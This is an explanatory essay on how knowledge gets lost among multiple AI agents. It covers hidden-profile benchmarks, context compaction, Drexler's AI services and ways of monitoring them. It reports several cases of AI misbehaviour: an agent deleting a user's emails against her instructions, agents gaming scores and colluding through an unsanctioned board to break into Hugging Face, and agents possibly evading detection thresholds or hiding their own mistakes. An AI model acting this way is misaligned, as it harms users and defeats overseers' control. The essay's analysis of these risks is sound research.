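In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested language models on hidden profiles, tasks in which human groups often fail. In one of the 65 tasks in their test, HiddenBench, four agents choose one of three places to take refuge. All four read that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also read that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent reads that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other reads that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because it can also be reached by a driveway, but nobody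 tells the agents that they have different information.

Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept 57 of those, which GPT-4.1 agents could usually solve with all the facts but seldom with only their own share. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average. When the facts were divided among a group, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%.

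Forgetting caused much of the failure in human groups, but it probably doesn't explain the failures here, because the agents' facts stay in their context windows during these short discussions. The weaker groups agreed before the decisive facts had come up, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town", and their members did not ask what the others knew. In the better groups, agents said that a point was new to them, asked for missing facts and gave reasons for disagreeing.

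After discussion, people did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that Li and colleagues designed. Discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

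Changing the agents' instructions helped only partly. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 37% when told that their information differed and 47% when told to share everything. Changing the procedure had a much larger effect on a sample of 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
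| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favorite, then sums up the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically includes everything it has | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once the conversation included them, so most of the loss happened before that. The improvements may be smaller on other tasks, because Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks.

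Full disclosure is easy when a task has about a dozen facts. At the online shop, the workers would have to send the coordinator all 150,000 words, which would defeat the purpose of having workers. The procedure in the third row is more practical, but it depends on each agent recognizing which of its facts are worth mentioning.

A dissenter can raise or lower a group's accuracy, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Larger groups also seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and groups of seven had only five tasks, so size may not be the reason.

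### Splitting up a calculation

HiddenBench agents don't know that the other agents have different facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty, because each agent knew that it had only part of the data. The study used 30 kinds of computing problem, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting the list, and divided the data equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents could communicate freely, but each had to submit the complete answer.

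The best of the three models Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 37% of the time. They also gave all the data to a single agent to check that the problems themselves were not too hard. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time alone and 41% when the data was split evenly between two agents. But a single agent given the data meant for 100 agents solved only 20% of even the simplest problems, while 100 agents solved 10%.

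Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it, which is nearly the opposite of what HiddenBench found. The difference is partly due to the tasks. In HiddenBench, anyone who hears about the river and the dam can see that the bridge is dangerous, but in Liu and colleagues' tasks, sorting a long list takes many correct steps after an agent receives the data.

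The paper's classification of failures also supports its conclusion less strongly than claimed. In 37% of the classified runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 29%, agents had received all the data but miscalculated, and in 30% they submitted conflicting answers. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Collecting too little information was therefore at least as common as combining it wrongly.

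The experiment also tested a shared file system, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with it than when agents broadcast their messages to everyone (32% against 40%). On the hardest problems, groups did worse when one agent emerged as leader, because it had to process more data than it could handle. Designs with a coordinator may have the same problem, but neither HiddenBench nor Silo-Bench appointed one in advance, so their results apply more to groups of equals than to the usual arrangement with a coordinator.

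All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether models released in 2026 have narrowed the gap. *Consilience* (August 2026), a proposal for controlling how agents communicate, still described existing methods as "only partial solutions". But agents have since coordinated on a much larger scale outside such tests. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board while trying to game their scoring, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The agents evidently passed on enough information to act together, but the incident does not show how much useful information they failed to pass on.

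### Failures in ordinary runs

Like the experiments with people, HiddenBench cannot show how often groups lose knowledge in ordinary work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems doing more typical tasks. Human experts studied records of the agents' work and defined 14 types of failure, which a language model can then identify in many more runs. The table gives the types closest to lost knowledge, as shares of the failures found in 1,642 runs.

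| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent withheld information | 0.85% |
| An agent ignored another's input | 1.9% |
| The conversation restarted unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| An agent lost earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| An agent did not ask for clarification | 6.8% |

Together these make up about 15% of the failures. In most of the others, the agents had the information they needed but still failed, for example by disobeying the task's instructions or acting against their own reasoning.

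Withholding may be rare here because the agents had little to withhold. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in these systems shared a coordinator and a workspace. Withholding seems to be more common when agents have private facts. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same list to small models on tasks that included HiddenBench, and a language model judge found withholding in 18.5% of conversations. That figure is a share of conversations, while Cemri and colleagues' percentages are shares of failures, so the two are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

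A group can also lose a fact or a correct answer after somebody has stated it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in fields such as medicine, coding and finance. Many of the problems began only when the agents first saw each other's answers. Some groups then settled on a wrong answer and suppressed a correct one that a minority had given. In a human meeting, a minority may give in to a superior or want to be liked. The agents had no careers at stake, but something in how they respond to disagreement produced a similar result.

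### The instruction that disappeared

An agent can also lose knowledge between stages of its own work. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, many systems use compaction, in which a language model replaces the earlier text with a summary. The agent then depends on that summary, much as a nurse starting a shift depends on the previous nurse's notes.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching the agent "speedrun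 deleting your inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes a reported attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

Yue herself blamed compaction. Another user suspected that she had left other instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested her explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by running a similar task 100 times. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 runs. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 runs, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with two of the 25 runs in which the summary kept the instruction (8%). Compaction is therefore a plausible cause of what happened to Yue, although the experiment cannot prove it.

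Wang and colleagues then hid similar instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the conversations in several ways. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The summaries tended to keep the task's goal, its current state and the next steps, so "clean up the inbox" could survive without "ask me first". Many of the conversations were made by joining unrelated ones, which could have made an early instruction look out of date. But even when instructions occurred naturally in long coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

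Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect with seven newer models. Each agent received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule while it was still in the context window, but 30% did after compaction replaced the earlier text with a summary. Chen then had three language models check whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. Of the agents whose summaries had lost the rule, 40% broke it, compared with none of those whose summaries had kept it.

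Chen also gave agents summaries written by other models. An agent using GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summary and 53% of the time with one written by DeepSeek's model. The agent was the same, so the difference came from the summary. This is very close to what Vaughan calls information dependence, since the agent had no other record to check the summary against.

Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organization, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Training often leads models to refuse requests that would break these general rules, even when the rules aren't written down. A company's spending limit, however, exists only in the text the company gives the agent, and a summary can omit it.

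Chen made the summaries very short, so the losses may be smaller in ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% with a 15-word limit. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows and found that compacting the text as early as 160,000 tokens or as late as 380,000 made no meaningful difference to their performance on long tasks. But a measure of completed tasks can miss a lost instruction, because an agent that empties an inbox without permission may still score well for tidying it.

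An agent that works for days may compact its text many times. If each compaction independently kept 17% of instructions, about 3% would survive two. The true figure is probably higher, because an instruction that survives the first compaction is then in a much shorter text, and Wang and colleagues found that fewer instructions disappear from short texts. Information that systems store for later use can also change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which rewritten memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it.

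The most effective remedy in both experiments was to store instructions separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions this way, and Chen's agents no longer broke any rules. This works for a sentence like "don't delete anything" because it is recognizable as an instruction from the start. It would help less with the slightly warm server at the online shop, because nobody knows the detail matters until they see the network delay.

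### Tests without colleagues

Most tests of AI models do not require the models to get information from anyone else. Barres and colleagues describe an employee who must work out other employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former staff.

Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In 66 of them, the distribution of information was part of the challenge, but this usually meant reconciling contradictory sources or finding facts in several places. Only four involved knowledge held by colleagues. Even among 523 benchmarks chosen because they involved organizations or games, only 19 included knowledge held by colleagues or other members of an organization. The researchers used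 a language model to classify the benchmarks from their published descriptions, so they may have missed some. But their count would have to be many times too low to change the conclusion that benchmarks seldom test how models deal with knowledge held by colleagues.

This could affect the agents as well as what we know about them, because developers work to improve what benchmarks measure. Training mostly on complete problems gives a model little practice in asking what is missing.

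### Structure or training?

Dividing the facts among agents does not fully explain the losses on HiddenBench, because the 15 models lost different amounts. Discussion left GPT-5-Nano's accuracy unchanged but raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 45 percentage points, to 67%. Larger models and better individual reasoners did not reliably do better in discussion. The differences probably come partly from training, which can affect, for instance, how readily a model agrees with what it has just read.

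Training does not obviously remove the problem. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, small models apparently learned to ignore their teammates less and ask for clarification more often, but the share of conversations with withheld information stayed almost the same, at 18.7%. Larger models might learn more from the same training.

There is also good evidence that structure matters. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 31 points lower when its group had to pool the facts than when one agent had them all. Changing who had to say what, and when, recovered most of the loss without any retraining. The same division of information can therefore lower scores a lot or very little, depending on the agents' habits and the procedure they follow. Vaughan's theory concerns organizations whose members were already trying to find errors, whereas many of these agents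 made little effort.

How much knowledge agents lose in real work is harder to judge, because most of the group tests are short. Over a longer project, agents could recover missing knowledge by searching records, returning to a question or finding out which colleague to ask. They would also exchange more summaries and go through more compactions, which might lose more of it. The experiments so far do not show whether the gains or the losses would be larger.

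## Would specialized AI services create structural secrecy by design?

Some AI researchers want to divide information among AI systems on purpose. They argue that many narrow systems, each with a limited view, would be safer than one that sees everything. If they are right, the limited views that make this arrangement safer may also cause it to lose knowledge.

### Many bounded systems in place of one agent

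Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a book-length case for this arrangement, which he called comprehensive AI services, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. AI developers already build systems that perform particular tasks. Drexler argued that as developers automate more of their own work, they can build such systems faster, until there is an AI service for almost any task, including developing new services. In his account, the services together could do anything a general agent could, although no single service would need every ability. He objected to the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single general agent improves itself and pursues its own goals.

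Drexler (2019), in the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, calls the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought that developers were already heading this way and would be safer if they kept to it. Four years later, he thought the model still fit well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

A language model brings broad knowledge to every task, so a service built on one is narrow mainly in its instructions, its tools and the documents it can access. Drexler had already argued that broad knowledge need not be dangerous. Knowledge of sport and chemistry improves a translation system, but the system still only translates. The limit that matters for structural secrecy is on information about current circumstances, such as which vials arrived this morning, which a service can lack even if it has extensive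 knowledge of pharmacology.

### Why separation makes collusion harder

People who don't fully trust an AI system can have other AI systems criticize its answers. A familiar objection is that very capable systems might collude to deceive everyone. Drexler replied that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. He would therefore use many different systems and have some of them look for faults in the others' answers. Each would start every task from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier tasks, and would receive only the information relevant to its task, "typically omitting knowledge of general circumstances".

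These limits work even if nobody understands what goes on inside a system, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

Suppose a deception succeeds only if ten systems all go along with it, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. All ten will go along about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). If the ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 50%, which is why Drexler's argument depends on diversity among the systems.

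The same multiplication of probabilities also hinders honest services. If a danger becomes apparent only when three services each pass on one fact, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, all three facts arrive one time in eight. A service that knows nothing about the wider situation also has little reason to think its fact is worth passing on. The conditions that disrupt collusion therefore overlap with those in which Vaughan's honest engineers and managers failed to learn from each other. However, the designer can require honest services to disclose certain facts, while colluding services would have to find each other without help.

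Drexler recognized that combinations of services could behave in risky ways nobody intended, and he called for more study of how to avoid this. He was concerned there with what the services might do together, but they might also collectively fail to detect something.

### Which of Vaughan's sources carry over?

Suppose the hospital with the double-strength vials hands the work to three AI services. The purchasing service orders the heart drug from a new supplier and records the new strength in its own file. The dosing service converts prescriptions from milligrams to millilitres, using a table that assumes the old strength. The equipment service takes the bedside scanners offline for an update and switches the ward to the approved paper procedure. Each tells a coordinating agent that it has finished its task, and the coordinator tells the director of nursing that everything is in order. The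 patient gets a double dose even though none of the AIs hides anything.

The table compares the main sources of structural secrecy that Vaughan lists with their counterparts in such a system.

| Source in an organization | Counterpart among AI services | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labor | Each service sees only the data for its own task | Yes |
| Levels of management | Coordinators condense what the services report | Yes, perhaps with fewer levels |
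| Physical distance | Access permissions | Yes, in a stricter form |
| Specialized language | Fixed message formats | Partly |
| Changing technology | Updates that alter how a service behaves | Yes, for the people in charge |
| Too much paper | Logs of every action | Yes, mainly for human overseers |

Services may need fewer levels of management than people do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that builds on Drexler's model, points out that a coordinating agent could in principle deal directly with every other agent. Removing a level removes one chance for a caveat to be lost. But a coordinator with 200 services still has to condense what they send, and a summary such as "everything is in order" leaves out almost all of it.

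Permissions can make contact between AI services impossible, whereas distance only makes contact between people unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which tools it may use and which databases it may read. They would also put firewalls between groups of agents, so that an agent that runs code, for example, could call one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This friction is meant to prevent a sudden jump in what the agents can do collectively, but it could also prevent harmless inquiries like a nurse's call to the pharmacy about an unfamiliar vial.

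People can try to get around their organization's structure, as Columbia's engineers did with their own e-mail groups. A service with strict permissions can't do this unless its designers have given it a way to.

Jargon should cause less trouble, since services built on similar language models can usually interpret each other's terms. But software components often exchange data in fixed formats. If the purchasing service's messages have fields only for the item, quantity and delivery date, they can't include the strength.

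The people who supervise the system become overloaded instead. If the services take a million actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to read each log entry, reading them all would require about 350 people working eight-hour days. A monitoring program could cut the log to a thousand suspicious entries, which one person could read in a morning. But if it selects entries that look alarming individually, it will discard the ones about a new supplier, a dose calculation and a scanner update.

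Tomašev and colleagues recommend automated monitoring because they expect agents to interact far too often for human overseers to follow. This would be another case of information dependence, with overseers relying on the monitor for information instead of on the work group.

### What services have that departments lack

Investigators at GM had to rely on employees who took no notes at critical meetings, whereas AI services can record everything they send and receive. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so that nobody can alter an old entry undetected. They want the logs to include the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the state of its environment. An investigator could then establish what information the dosing service had on a given day, without the hindsight that comes from collecting all the files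 afterwards.

Designers can also replay events, which nobody can do with NASA's decisions about the boosters. The hospital could run its dosing service a hundred times with the new vial strength added to its input. If the service corrected the dose in 95 runs, the missing fact almost certainly mattered. This would be a much better test of structural secrecy than any disaster, although it would not show whether the service would have requested the fact.

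Questioning a service also takes little effort, since it can answer the same question at any hour, as often as anyone likes. But it is hard to know what to ask. The service's account of its own reasoning may also be wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that techniques for looking inside models can't yet replace testing how they behave.

Shared training could spread a lesson much faster than a bulletin does. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which improve through a central process that draws on the whole fleet's experience. If a thousand hospitals use the same services and the developer promptly corrects each new error, each hospital has about a one in a thousand chance of being where a given error first appears. But the developer can correct an error only after someone recognizes it and traces its cause. Shared training also tends to reduce the diversity that Drexler wants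 for catching deception. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Designers may give AI services something like a career to protect. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents earn reputations and put down deposits before they take on high-stakes tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found it had been malicious or negligent. Suppose the dosing service finds signs that it has been getting doses wrong. If it reported them, it could lose its deposit and future work. If developers keep the services that lose the fewest deposits, they may end up with services that seldom report their own mistakes. The market could instead pay for such reports, much as some organizations promise not to punish employees who admit an error.

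### Hiding information on purpose

Software designers have long considered it good practice to hide the details of one component from the others. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module of a program should hide a design decision, a principle programmers call information hiding. Suppose a calendar module stores each date as a number of days. Other modules can get the current date from it without any information about how it stores dates. A programmer can later change the storage method without rewriting the rest of the program.

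The rule is safe only if the designer knows which facts other modules rely on. The hospital's purchasing service treats the strength of a vial as an internal detail, although the dosing service depends on it. This is a bad division by Parnas's standard, but the strength had not changed for six years, so the designers had no reason to notice the dependence.

Need-to-know rules serve a different purpose, protecting secrets from spies and careless talk. *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021), an unpublished conference draft, examines the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project's leaders hid its aims from most of the more than 600,000 people who worked on it over the years. Many learned what they had been making from President Truman's radio announcement of the bombing of Hiroshima. Borpujari writes that such rules reduce opportunities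 to exchange and combine knowledge, which an inventive project needs.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project knew that workers would have wanted the information withheld from them, so they were concealing it as well as compartmentalizing it. "Concealment" is an odd word for designing a dosing service without access to a database, because the service has no desire to know what the database contains.

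A deliberate barrier can still cause structural secrecy, in Vaughan's sense, if it also blocks information that nobody chose to hide. Suppose the hospital's designers don't want the price of a drug to influence its dose, so they block the dosing service from the purchasing file, which also contains the strength of each vial. Hiding the price is compartmentalization because the designers chose to do it, but the loss of the vial strength, which they did not choose, is structural secrecy.

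The loss may also have been foreseeable, in the general sense that blocking a file will eventually hide something useful, but it can still be structural secrecy. Anyone at NASA could have foreseen that its two-page summaries would leave out something important, and Vaughan still counts the result as structural secrecy. It is no longer structural secrecy if a designer realizes that the file contains the strength and leaves the block in place to meet a deadline, because she has then knowingly accepted a specific danger. If she avoids an expensive repair by skipping the test that would have revealed the problem, that is strategic ignorance. Structural secrecy "by design" therefore accurately describes the barrier, but usually not the particular facts it hides.

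### A critic that can't see the sources

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working system that writes documents from a set of sources. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic, which is deliberately not given the sources, then scores the argument out of 100. A draft that scores below 85 usually goes back to the Composer.

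The Critic can't look at the sources even if another agent tells it to, because it lacks the software function that lists them. Waites contrasts this with human reviewers, who can break a rule about what they may read. His reason for the restriction is that a reviewer who knows good evidence exists may overlook a draft's failure to present it.

The system worked on 474 tasks and completed 69% of them, at an average cost of $0.29 each. The Corroborator judged 733 drafts and flagged 381 (52%) as fabricated. In the 98 projects with full scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last.

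"Fabricated" covers more than invented content here. While the system was writing its own documentation, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row, partly because they described real features that the source documents did not mention. In another task, the Composer had to summarize the themes of a literature review, but its source was only a list of search results. It invented some themes in its first draft. In its second, it acknowledged the problem and asked for clarification, and the Corroborator marked that as fabricated too.

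The Composer could not ask the user its question because only the Concierge agent is allowed to ask users anything. Its third draft was a plain list of papers, which the Critic scored at 28. In the fourth, the Composer openly refused to invent themes and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored it at 85. Waites presents this as a structure that makes honesty the best strategy. It also resembles structural secrecy, since the Composer had identified the problem by its second draft but had no direct way to tell the person who set the task.

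The results do not show that keeping the sources from the Critic helped, because Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a Critic that could see everything. He describes his observations as grounds for such experiments. He takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of real quality control, but a checker that accepted half the drafts at random would produce much the same split. The rise in scores is also partly built in, because the Composer normally keeps revising until the Critic approves the draft. All the agents used models from one family, Claude 4.5, and a person supervised them throughout. The system also analysed its own logs and drafted the paper under Waites's direction.

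The design also has a gap between its two reviewers. If nine sources support a treatment, a tenth reports that patients died, and the Composer leaves out the tenth, every claim in the draft still has support, so the Corroborator can pass it. The Critic may find the argument complete because nothing it receives mentions the tenth source. The Corroborator has that source, but its task is to check the claims in the draft, and the deaths aren't mentioned there. Marshall's one-page summary for NASA headquarters left out temperature in much the same way.

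### Dangers that appear only across services

Two reviewers can each catch what the other misses if the designer knows in advance what each should look for. But if nobody anticipated a danger, every service may miss it, however carefully each does its own job, because none was designed to look for it.

Tomašev and colleagues think the most serious danger of this kind is that a network of limited agents could collectively reach general intelligence without anyone immediately recognizing it. Each agent might still look limited when tested alone. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters in the record of who communicates with whom. They would hide the details of this monitoring from the agents, because agents that knew the detection thresholds might adjust their behavior to stay just below them.

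Drexler similarly suggests watching which services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also used one for synthesizing nerve poisons, an overseer could see that something was wrong without reading any messages. This is an advantage over a human organization, where nobody has a full list of who asked whom for what. But watching for suspicious requests would miss the hospital's problem, which came from a request that the dosing service never made.

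Compartmentalization may also fail at its main purpose, preventing collusion between agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from each other. Separation may therefore keep information from overseers more reliably than it keeps agents from coordinating, and a designer could lose knowledge without gaining much protection.

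Whether the risk of a leak justifies missed connections between services depends on what could go wrong. If a service handles instructions for making a dangerous virus, one leak could do more harm than many missed connections, so strict separation makes sense. A hospital's dosing service is more likely to cause harm through an ordinary mistake, so it seems better to share information by default and require a specific reason for each restriction, as with the price of the drug.

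### Remedies and what they give up

A designer who wants to keep some separation can still reduce what it hides. The table applies four possible remedies to the hospital.

| Remedy | What it could do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident records | Prevent the second double dose | The first patient's safety |
| A reviewer with access to everything | Connect the three facts before anyone is hurt | Much of the protection that separation provides |
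| Evidence passed on with conclusions | Show the coordinator the new strength | Time, privacy and some resistance to collusion |
| A list of each service's assumptions | Trigger a check when the supplier changes | Very little, but it covers only what someone lists |

Tomašev and colleagues would restrict incident records to approved human overseers and designated monitoring systems, so that other agents could not use them to find weaknesses. An accident at another hospital would then not change how the dosing service behaves until someone changed its instructions. Recording near misses as well as accidents would help, but only if someone recognizes them.

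A reviewer with access to everything comes closest to the outsider who could work out all of a group's distributed knowledge. But the reviewer would still have to figure out which reports to combine. With 200 services, there are more than 1.3 million possible sets of three, and each service may send many reports a day. The reviewer is also a single point of failure, because anyone who corrupts it can see the whole system. One precaution is to let it raise alarms but take no other action. Drexler similarly distinguishes monitoring a process from taking part in it, and he notes that monitoring from outside need not slow the work.

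Of the remedies, passing on evidence has the most direct experimental support, because groups of agents did best on HiddenBench when they automatically shared everything. A hospital's services hold far too much information to share all of it, and some of it is confidential. They could instead attach a link to the evidence behind each conclusion, which the recipient would open only when in doubt. This would save a lot of reading, but the coordinator at the hospital had no doubts and so would not have opened the link.

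Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents a fee for adding repetitive material to a shared database, because repetitive entries make useful ones harder to find. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable one. The fee addresses overload, but a second copy of a fact can reveal a mistake in the first, as in the hidden-profile experiments. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some redundancy may be desirable.

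Borpujari finds that people on the Manhattan Project sometimes compromised between sharing a secret and hiding it by telling others that it existed, or telling them part of it. Borpujari argues that this kept much of the benefit of including them while still protecting the secret. Similarly, the purchasing service could announce that something about the heart drug had changed without sharing its file. The dosing service would then have a reason to ask what had changed, although agents in the experiments so far often failed to ask.
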